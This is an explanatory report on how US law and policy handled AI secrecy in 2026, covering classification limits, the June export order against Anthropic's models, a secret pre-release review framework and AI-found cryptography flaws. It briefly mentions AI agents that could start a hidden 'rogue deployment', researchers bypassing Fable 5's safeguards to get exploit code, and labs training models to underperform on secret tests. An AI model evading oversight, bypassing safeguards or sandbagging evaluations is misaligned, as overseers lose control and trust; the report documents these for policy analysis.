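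METR's *Progress Report* (2026) suggests how much such access can reveal. It concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without humans knowing. The public could learn this without seeing any of the companies' code.

News about internal models is of some use to a competitor, which can search more effectively once it knows a result is possible. A foreign spy may learn which lab is most worth stealing from. These are reasons to leave out technical details and perhaps to delay an announcement, but not to keep the regulator uninformed. The table applies the same reasoning to each of a lab's main secrets.

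| Secret | Competitors | Foreign states | Public | Regulator or auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold, unless the lab chooses an open release | Allow testing without a copy |
| Training methods and plans | Withhold for months | Withhold for months | Publish once rivals gain little | Share what an assessment needs |
| Raw reasoning | Withhold in bulk | Withhold in bulk | Publish summaries and examples | Share, with limits on volume |
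| Dangerous know-how | Share only to fix a common flaw | Withhold | Withhold until it is harmless, if ever | Share with a few vetted specialists |
| Accidents and failed tests | Warn if they face the same problem | Withhold unrepaired flaws | Publish after repairs | Share promptly |
| Abilities of unreleased models | Withhold technical details | Withhold technical details | Publish in general terms | Share, and allow testing |

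## What secrecy can the US government already impose on a private lab?

The US government's main power to classify covers only its own information, so it cannot classify a private lab's research just to keep it from foreign rivals. Congress made an exception for nuclear weapons but has passed nothing similar for AI. Officials can instead use export control law, which restricts who may receive a technology without classifying it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used that law to bar every foreign national from two of Anthropic's models.

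### The ownership test

The Obama administration's Executive Order 13526 applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. This limit is both a condition for classifying anything and part of the order's definition of "information".

Suppose a lab trains a model with its investors' money. The government does not own the weights and did not make or commission them. Officials might argue that they control the weights if, for example, a regulation governed how the lab stored them. The order doesn't define control, but a reading that loose would let the government classify the files of almost any regulated company.

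The government can classify work that it pays a lab to produce for it. If a lab builds a special version of its model for an intelligence agency, for example, officials may classify that version. They may also classify their own findings. If federal testers found that a commercial model could break into a military network, their report could be Secret even though anyone could buy access to the model. The lab's engineers might then need clearances to read about a weakness in their product.

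The order also forbids officials from classifying "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". This gives AI research limited protection, because an official who expects AI to decide future wars could call almost any advance in training clearly related to national security. The ownership test is the more important limit for a privately funded lab.

A president could remove that test by issuing a new order, as Obama did when he replaced his predecessors' rules. But the current order's sanctions apply only to government employees and to the government's contractors, grantees and holders of its licenses or certificates. Changing a definition would not by itself give officials power over a company outside those groups. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a lab that thought officials had gone too far would have to sue under the Constitution or a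 statute.

### Nuclear secrets and the *Progressive* case

Under the Atomic Energy Act, whether information is Restricted Data depends on its subject, regardless of who owns it, so a physicist who worked out a warhead design alone at home would have created an official secret. The media lawyer James Goodale explained this theory in *‘Born Classified’* (Goodale, 1979), at the time of its most famous test. Under the theory, the government need not show that anyone had classified the information or taken it from the government.

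Officials have applied the act to private research, though rarely. They used it to classify SILEX, a privately developed process for enriching uranium with lasers. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, reported that the head of the Energy Department's classification office remembered at least one earlier case, which also involved separating isotopes with lasers.

The act could already cover some of what an AI lab produces. Its definition of Restricted Data doesn't mention who or what creates the information, so a model that worked out how to build a warhead might generate Restricted Data. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* asks how a model's developers could know about such a risk. A lab without cleared staff would struggle to check the model's answers, and the test itself might produce Restricted Data.

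A court considered the act's reach in 1979, after the freelance writer Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the technical details in a draft. The department replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued.

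In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine from publishing the technical passages while the case continued. This was a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance instead of punishing it afterward. US courts presume such orders are unconstitutional, and the judge believed no US court had issued one quite like it before.

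Warren found that Morland's article contained vital concepts missing from the public literature. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement from it, but found that it could help a medium-sized country get the bomb sooner by steering it away from approaches that don't work. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but that a later court could correct the error, whereas wrongly allowing it might lead to a nuclear war.

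The government had lost a similar case eight years earlier, when the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren pointed out that those documents were at least three years old and that the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment. He wrote that the "most vital difference" was that a specific statute covered the bomb article. But he weakened this point in his formal conclusions by adding that the danger would have justified an injunction even without a statute.

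The injunction failed to keep the secret. Other newspapers published the information, the government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No appeals court decided whether Warren was right, so his opinion shows what one judge accepted in a case about the hydrogen bomb and doesn't bind a court considering AI.

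### What an AI secrecy law would need

When Arvin Quist wrote *Security Classification of Information*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor were the only US statutes that had set up a program for restricting information. That makes them the obvious model for a law to keep AI research secret. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the 1954 act as a precedent for classifying AI research, and argues that Congress would have to grant the authority.

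Congress would first have to define what information the law covers. This was relatively easy for nuclear weapons, because the government had built the field in secret and few people had an innocent use for a warhead design. Machine learning developed in public, and the same technique may improve both a hacking tool and a translation app. A law covering all information about training advanced models would restrict university coursework. A narrower law, covering only techniques with a decisive military use, would be hard to obey. Researchers often can't tell how important an idea is when they have it; the transformer's inventors, for example, were working on machine translation.

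The law would also need to define an offense. The Atomic Energy Act punishes people who disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe it will injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, and it lets the government ask a court to stop them. Finally, an AI law would need a fast way to release information, because AI labs often rediscover one another's methods within months. The Energy Department can remove material from the Restricted Data category, but bomb designs become outdated slowly.

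Any such law would meet a free-speech challenge. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would be "a classic prior restraint". They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Rozenshtein (2024), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, similarly distinguished source code, which people use to express ideas to each other, from weights, which mainly give instructions to a machine.

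If they are right, the government would have the least power over the secrets that are hardest to guard. It could more easily forbid a lab to post its weights than stop a researcher from publishing a training method. Even a ban on posting weights might be struck down, since Mark and Scher regard limits on releasing open models as another kind of prior restraint. Courts have given little guidance on secrecy for private inventions. When a congressional committee examined secrecy orders on patent applications, no court had ruled on whether they violated the First Amendment.

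Warren's reasoning would partly help the government, because a good training method also saves a rival from dead ends, and he thought that even delaying a rival could justify secrecy. But he was weighing free speech against mass annihilation, and making a model cheaper to train is not a comparable danger by itself. The government would have to connect a particular paper to a particular catastrophe and explain why an American lab could not publish something that a Chinese lab had already posted online.

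### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The government can use export controls without classifying anything. These controls require a company to get a license before sending certain goods or technology to certain recipients, and officials can impose them quickly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department does this with "is-informed" letters, in which it privately tells a company that it now needs a license. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

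On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

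The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and already known.

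Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tried the exploit task on eight other models and that all of them succeeded, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this outcome, but it named the models, and the result suggests that the Amazon report is weak evidence of a danger unique to Fable. Officials may still have been right to worry about what Fable could do if someone found a better way to bypass its safeguards.

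On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government issued the letter without publishing it. Anthropic announced the order the same day but said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Three days later, Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) described a copy. Lutnick had written that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. Customers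 who had lost the models could not read the order until Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, four days after the government issued it.

On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had, whether he had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

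Lutnick partly relented on June 26. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list covered about 100 organizations, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

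| Who wanted access | License needed from June 12 | License needed from June 26 | License needed from June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens and permanent residents | None, but Anthropic had switched off both models | None, but only approved organizations got Mythos 5 back | None |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both models | Fable 5 only | None |
| Foreign employees of approved organizations | Both models | Fable 5 only | None |
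| All other foreign persons | Both models | Both models | None |

Because of the second letter, for four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could lawfully use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but still needed a license for the safer public version. The government had apparently decided to trust certain users with the powerful model while it kept negotiating the safeguards for everyone else.

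Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30. According to the *Financial Times*, as cited by Engadget, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but interrupted harmless coding work more often. The company promised government testers expanded early access to future models and their safeguards. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

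### Is using a model an export?

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's first letter gave two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. The second was a regulation that lets officials require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

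Neither the regulation nor the 2018 act fits the order well. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick's order applied equally to people elsewhere, such as a nurse in Norway. The four House members asked whether the department had skipped the 2018 act's requirements to consult other agencies and notify the public.

The order covered people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, the rule treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a chip designer in Texas shows controlled blueprints to a German colleague, then under the rule, the company has exported them to Germany. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

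But a deemed export requires a release of technology, and someone who sends a question to Fable 5 receives only an answer. The weights stay on servers that the user can't reach. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release. The Commerce Department stated in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology alone is not a release. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code.

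Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House voted 369 to 22 in January for a bill that would extend the law to let the department regulate remote access to controlled technology. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a power into law to settle doubts about whether it already exists.

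The government's best reply is that distillation, which requires only a model's answers, lets users obtain some of the technology behind the model. Harvard Law Review compares this to reconstructing the source code of ordinary software. Companies distribute programs as object code, which computers can run but people can hardly read. A determined engineer can partly reconstruct the readable source code from it, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers probably aren't a controlled release just because they can be used for distillation.

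Rozenshtein also suggests that a model's individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build, say, a cyber weapon. A control on dangerous answers would be easier to defend than a ban on all foreign use. But Lutnick's letter named the models, and the government would still have had to show that Anthropic's filters did not stop such answers.

The order had a stronger legal basis for the few foreign employees who handled the weights, because a copy of the weights is a copy of the technology. Even for those employees, the department had no standing rule to enforce. The Biden administration had issued a rule covering model weights in January 2025, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

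A court could have settled some of these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued the government in federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the export statute. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm. No judge ruled on the order's legality, so the department can make the same claim again.

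### Comparison with a security clearance

For 18 days in June, the government had a say in who could use Anthropic's models, including the company's own staff. Once Lutnick sent his letter, Anthropic risked prosecution if it let its foreign engineers use the models without a license. Security clearances are similar in that an employer can't decide alone who gets access.

But a clearance follows an investigation of one person, while the June order's restrictions depended only on nationality and residence. A Canadian engineer who had worked at Anthropic for years needed a license that an American with heavy debts and a criminal record did not. The order was also looser than a clearance for some of the people who most worry counterintelligence officers. A Chinese citizen with US permanent residency could lawfully have used Mythos 5 but would be ineligible for a clearance.

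The order also didn't include a need-to-know rule. As written, it left Americans free to use the models for any purpose Anthropic allowed. In practice, cleared officials lost access too. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reported that some NSA analysts received notice that they would lose the model. A rule based on clearances would have protected their access first. The June 26 list came closer to such a rule, because officials had judged particular organizations trustworthy, somewhat as they do for a facility clearance.

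The order also lacked the clearance system's procedures, and Anthropic did not get the specific reasons a refused applicant usually receives. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but they did not have to approve this letter, according to S&P Global (2026).

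The order restricted who could use two Anthropic products but did not make any information about them secret. Anthropic could still describe what the models could do, publish its objections and disclose the order itself. Lutnick's order was closer to controlling who could be a customer than to classification, which controls who may know what a document says. However, it would also have stopped Anthropic from posting the weights online, since foreigners could have downloaded them.

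The department's influence outlasted the license requirement. When the order ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other organizations, including partners abroad, could have Mythos 5. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409.

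## Does the US government secretly review models before release?

The US government has openly set up a program to review powerful AI models before release, but it keeps the program's tests and rules secret. President Trump ordered the program in June 2026 and called it voluntary. In December, Axios reported that his administration had rejected or pulled back several models, but Axios did not name the models or its sources.

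The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing some unreleased models when Trump's order gave an intelligence agency, the NSA, the job of deciding which models need special attention.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until August 1, to create a testing process and a framework for companies.

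The testing uses classified benchmarks, which are secret tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. After consulting CISA and White House advisers, the NSA director determines when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab has no guarantee of learning why they designated its model. The order does not make the model itself classified, and the lab can still describe it in public.

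Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure. The government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, insider threats and intellectual property, which are meant to protect the developer's secrets.

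The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be much earlier than public release. News reports often describe them as a period before public release, as the Associated Press did in O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Suppose a lab plans to give a model to a few security companies on September 1 and to the public on October 1. Under the order, the government could have the model from August 2, 60 days before the public. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, the government would have to wait until September 1.

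The 30-day period also counts back from a planned release date, so it can't be set if a lab plans to deploy a model only internally, however good the model is at hacking.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Formally, a lab can decline to take part.

### Releases to trusted partners

Anthropic was releasing a model to selected partners before Trump signed the order. On April 7 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and other organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in all the main operating systems and web browsers. The company said it had no plans to make the model generally available.

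Anthropic included Google, a direct competitor, which suggests it was holding the model back because of danger rather than competition. The evidence is not conclusive, because Google also sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service.

Anthropic published technical details only of flaws that already had a fix. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. Outsiders can't work out the document from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can check that the two match. This lets the company prove later what it knew in April without helping attackers in the meantime. Each secret is supposed to end when the flaw is fixed, much as some classified documents are released after a specified event.

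On June 2, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic said the expansion followed several weeks of work with the US government and others.

Later that month, the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, a family of three models led by GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. One unnamed source told Axios that the request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology.

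OpenAI confirmed that there had been a request. On June 26, its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* announced a limited preview for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Sam Altman, the chief executive, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026), which put the number of partners at 20.

A company that shares a list of names still decides who is on it, unless it needs approval for each customer. Altman's account is probably closer to what happened, since he had little reason to exaggerate the government's power to his own staff. O'Brien also reported that only customers the administration approved could use Sol.

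Sol had not reached OpenAI's highest category of cyber danger in the company's own tests, though OpenAI warned that tests can't capture every possible misuse. OpenAI said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

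| Date in 2026 | Model | Who got access | Who had the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations | Anthropic |
| June 2 | Mythos Preview | About 150 more | Anthropic, after working with US officials and others |
| June 26 | Mythos 5 | About 100 organizations | The Commerce Department, under its export-control order |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 | About 20 partners | The government, by Altman's account |
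| October 6 | Mythos 5.1 and other models | Security teams that apply and qualify | Anthropic |

In less than three months, the government went from discussing Anthropic's model with the company to deciding who could use new models from two labs. The labs' practice of limiting access to selected partners hardly changed, but much of the authority over it moved to the government.

### The August framework

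On August 3, a White House official said the framework had been finished on time. The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials discussed it with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give details only to companies in the process.

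The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented labs from sharing models with other governments. The order calls for classified benchmarks but does not require officials to keep the framework itself secret, so they chose to withhold it.

Public information about the government's AI rulebook comes mostly from unnamed people. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. Her source said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies will review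 them.

During a review, the government will reportedly require high-security environments and detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". It is unclear whose employees this means, but Nolan thinks it may mean the lab's own. If she is right, the government would decide for up to a month which of a company's staff could use the company's own model. The text of the order does not give the government that power.

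The White House told major developers that the testing program would not include open-weight models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). This is an odd gap in a security program, because a company can switch off a closed model but cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials most.

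Smaller and open-source labs complained about generally being left out when the White House previewed the framework to a selected group of companies, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

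The exclusion could also help these labs, since they can release a model without waiting for a review. The benefit depends on whether their customers care about NSA testing, as a bank might but a hobbyist probably won't.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not say whether any developer had given it an unreleased one, and Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the review program was fully operating. Access can also mean using models rather than reviewing them. The NSA decides which models are dangerously good at hacking, but it also wants models that hack well for its own work. The *New York Times* had reported that the agency was using a version of Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese and Russian ones.

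In June the administration told CAISI, the government's civilian testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized by Gizmodo. The order came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

### The report of rejected models

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios on December 6, VandeHei (2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release. He added that "the administration has rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. Most of the article was about a request that the labs pause some cryptography research.

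VandeHei did not identify the models, the companies or his sources for this claim, or say how many people had confirmed it. He wrote only that he had picked it up during a week spent between Washington and San Francisco. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, repeated the report for The Next Web but said the outlet had not independently verified it.

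The claim is also ambiguous. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and the White House delayed GPT-5.6 the same month. Those three public cases might account for most of the "several". "Rejected" might mean that officials opposed a release, a lab dropped its plans after a bad test result, or an agency declined to use a model itself. VandeHei attributed the rejections to the administration as a whole, so the NSA may not have made them.

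Anthropic and OpenAI both immediately disclosed the government's restrictions in June, which is some evidence against there having been many secret rejections. But those restrictions affected products that customers already had or were expecting. If officials objected to a model that no outsider had heard of, a lab could quietly drop it. The public knows that Anthropic and OpenAI have much stronger models than they sell, but outsiders cannot tell whether the companies or the government decided to keep those models internal.

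### Is the review voluntary?

Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 prevents officials from treating section 3 as a source of licensing power. It doesn't cancel their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves, so the government may still be able to reject a model, even though that seems like licensing. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different law to issue its June export-control order against Anthropic.

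Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit system without authority from an existing or new statute. If that is right, officials who rejected a model could stop its release only if they had another legal power to do so or the lab agreed.

A lab may agree because it expects worse if it refuses. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system and describes the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after that action. In July, the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau reminded companies that it had tools to use against those that did not follow the voluntary process. This on-the-record statement is better evidence of pressure than the timing of OpenAI's decision.

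Conservatives have made the same criticism. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could be more burdensome than the Biden administration's rules. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned in June that restricting access to the best American models would undermine the president's own strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

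Companies may also have their own reasons to take part. OpenAI called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability", so it saw cooperation as the quickest way to market. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that voluntary programs tend to become expected practice once most of an industry joins. A lab that stayed out might then have to explain why to customers and insurers, even if the government never threatened it.

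Export-control letters are private, so the government could use one to block a model without telling the public, and the lab might also prefer to keep quiet. VandeHei did not report that the government had done this.

### Should the rules be public?

In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. They wrote in a letter that the government has "a fundamental responsibility to share the parameters of the process" (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). One of the organizers, Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the framework is the only federal check on AI models before deployment and that Congress needs to see it before writing its own rules. Five Democratic senators had already demanded an unclassified explanation of the standards for restricting models, according to Spencer Fane.

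Critics also worry about favoritism. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that, before an election, secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that anyone has done this, and it accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. But without published criteria, an excluded company or group would struggle to show that officials had treated it unfairly.

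There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. If a lab knew the questions, it could train its model to do badly on them and escape designation. A test that used real, unpatched software flaws would also give attackers a list of targets if it leaked.

A columnist for Semafor defended the secrecy on different grounds, writing that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He argued that the science of AI safety is too young for the government to certify a model as safe, and that the review mainly gives officials a head start on what is coming. Officials would want to keep what they learn about cyberattack and defense private anyway. VandeHei also approved, calling the cooperation between the government and the labs "smart, proactive thinking".

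The argument that there is little to disclose doesn't support withholding the framework, because a thin document would reveal little to a foreign spy. The argument is more convincing as a reason not to assume officials are hiding something sinister.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes keeping the tests classified but publishing the rules. Export controls have long worked this way. The government published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance levels that triggered a control, but kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, officials could publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review, or a limit on the computing power used in training.

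De Mooy warns that a computing limit works only as a first screen. An earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for the same performance every eight months. At that rate, a lab could match a two-year-old model trained with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth as many, about 1.25 × 10²⁵, which is well under the limit.

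She also wants models to be released after review unless the government invokes a specific legal power, and she wants labs to get written reasons and an appeal. Classification already has rules for when secrecy ends and a panel that hears challenges. Executive Order 14409 has no appeal for a lab that disagrees with the NSA director, and no stated consequence if the 30 days run out before officials decide.

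De Mooy argues that classification should protect technical findings but "not the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself". She suggests publishing annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Those figures would show whether officials had really rejected several models, without revealing any test questions.

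## What does the cryptography dispute of late 2026 show?

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The labs reported the weaknesses to the US government and withheld the details from the public. According to several news reports, the NSA asked them to pause such research and drafted rules that would require security clearances for some of it. The dispute is the closest public case to classified research inside a frontier lab, although no official has said that the findings are classified.

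### The discovery and the warning

Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but no published method can recover the primes from a large enough product in a practical time. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on this problem, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different one. A powerful quantum computer could solve both, so governments and companies have spent years preparing to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which uses other mathematics.

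AI may leave them less time than they expected. VandeHei reported that the labs and the Trump administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

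On December 2, the NSA and two other federal offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate release, the NSA urged owners of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) noted that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms. Bitcoin then lost more than 20 percent of its value, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026).

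In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but don't affect the federal post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

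Anthropic had published a different result on November 30, which caused some confusion. Its models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers said the attack would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic therefore published a harmless attack on post-quantum cryptography and kept secret a more worrying one on the older cryptography.

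Even the secret attack may be impractical today. Cryptographers call an algorithm broken if an attack needs fewer steps than its design was meant to require, even if nobody could carry it out. The best published attack on a common type of elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A hypothetical attack taking 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be about 268 million times faster, but a computer performing a billion billion steps a second would still need roughly 40,000 years to finish it. The real figures are secret, so outsiders can't tell how far the discovery is from a usable attack.

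### Who knows the details

Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines". They also did not name the affected algorithms. They had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, so officials at least influenced the decision.

A few outsiders know more than the public. The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed but he could not share all the details.

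Academic cryptographers have said little. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) wrote that, as he understood it, those who knew were "sworn to secrecy". If they spoke publicly, they risked losing access to information about the most important event of their careers. That risk strongly deters a researcher, even without the threat of prosecution.

The government told operators of sensitive systems to find and remove several encryption methods, including some widely used to protect websites, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptographic software library, inferred from the list that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, another security expert, said a reliable source had told him that one such curve was broken.

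Officials can hide how an attack works, but they can't easily ask people to replace its target without revealing what it is. Soghoian thinks they have disclosed less than defenders need. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptography standards, issued a short statement on December 3 that named no algorithms. Soghoian warned that panic could lead companies to rush their upgrades and take down important systems.

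### Conflicting accounts of the pause

The joint statement does not announce a pause in research. Reports of one come mainly from unnamed sources, and they differ on the dates.

| Lab | When it reportedly paused | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October | One of two unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters |
| Google | November | Reuters' two sources |
| OpenAI | Shortly before November 30 | The Information, which gave no exact date; Wheatley says November |

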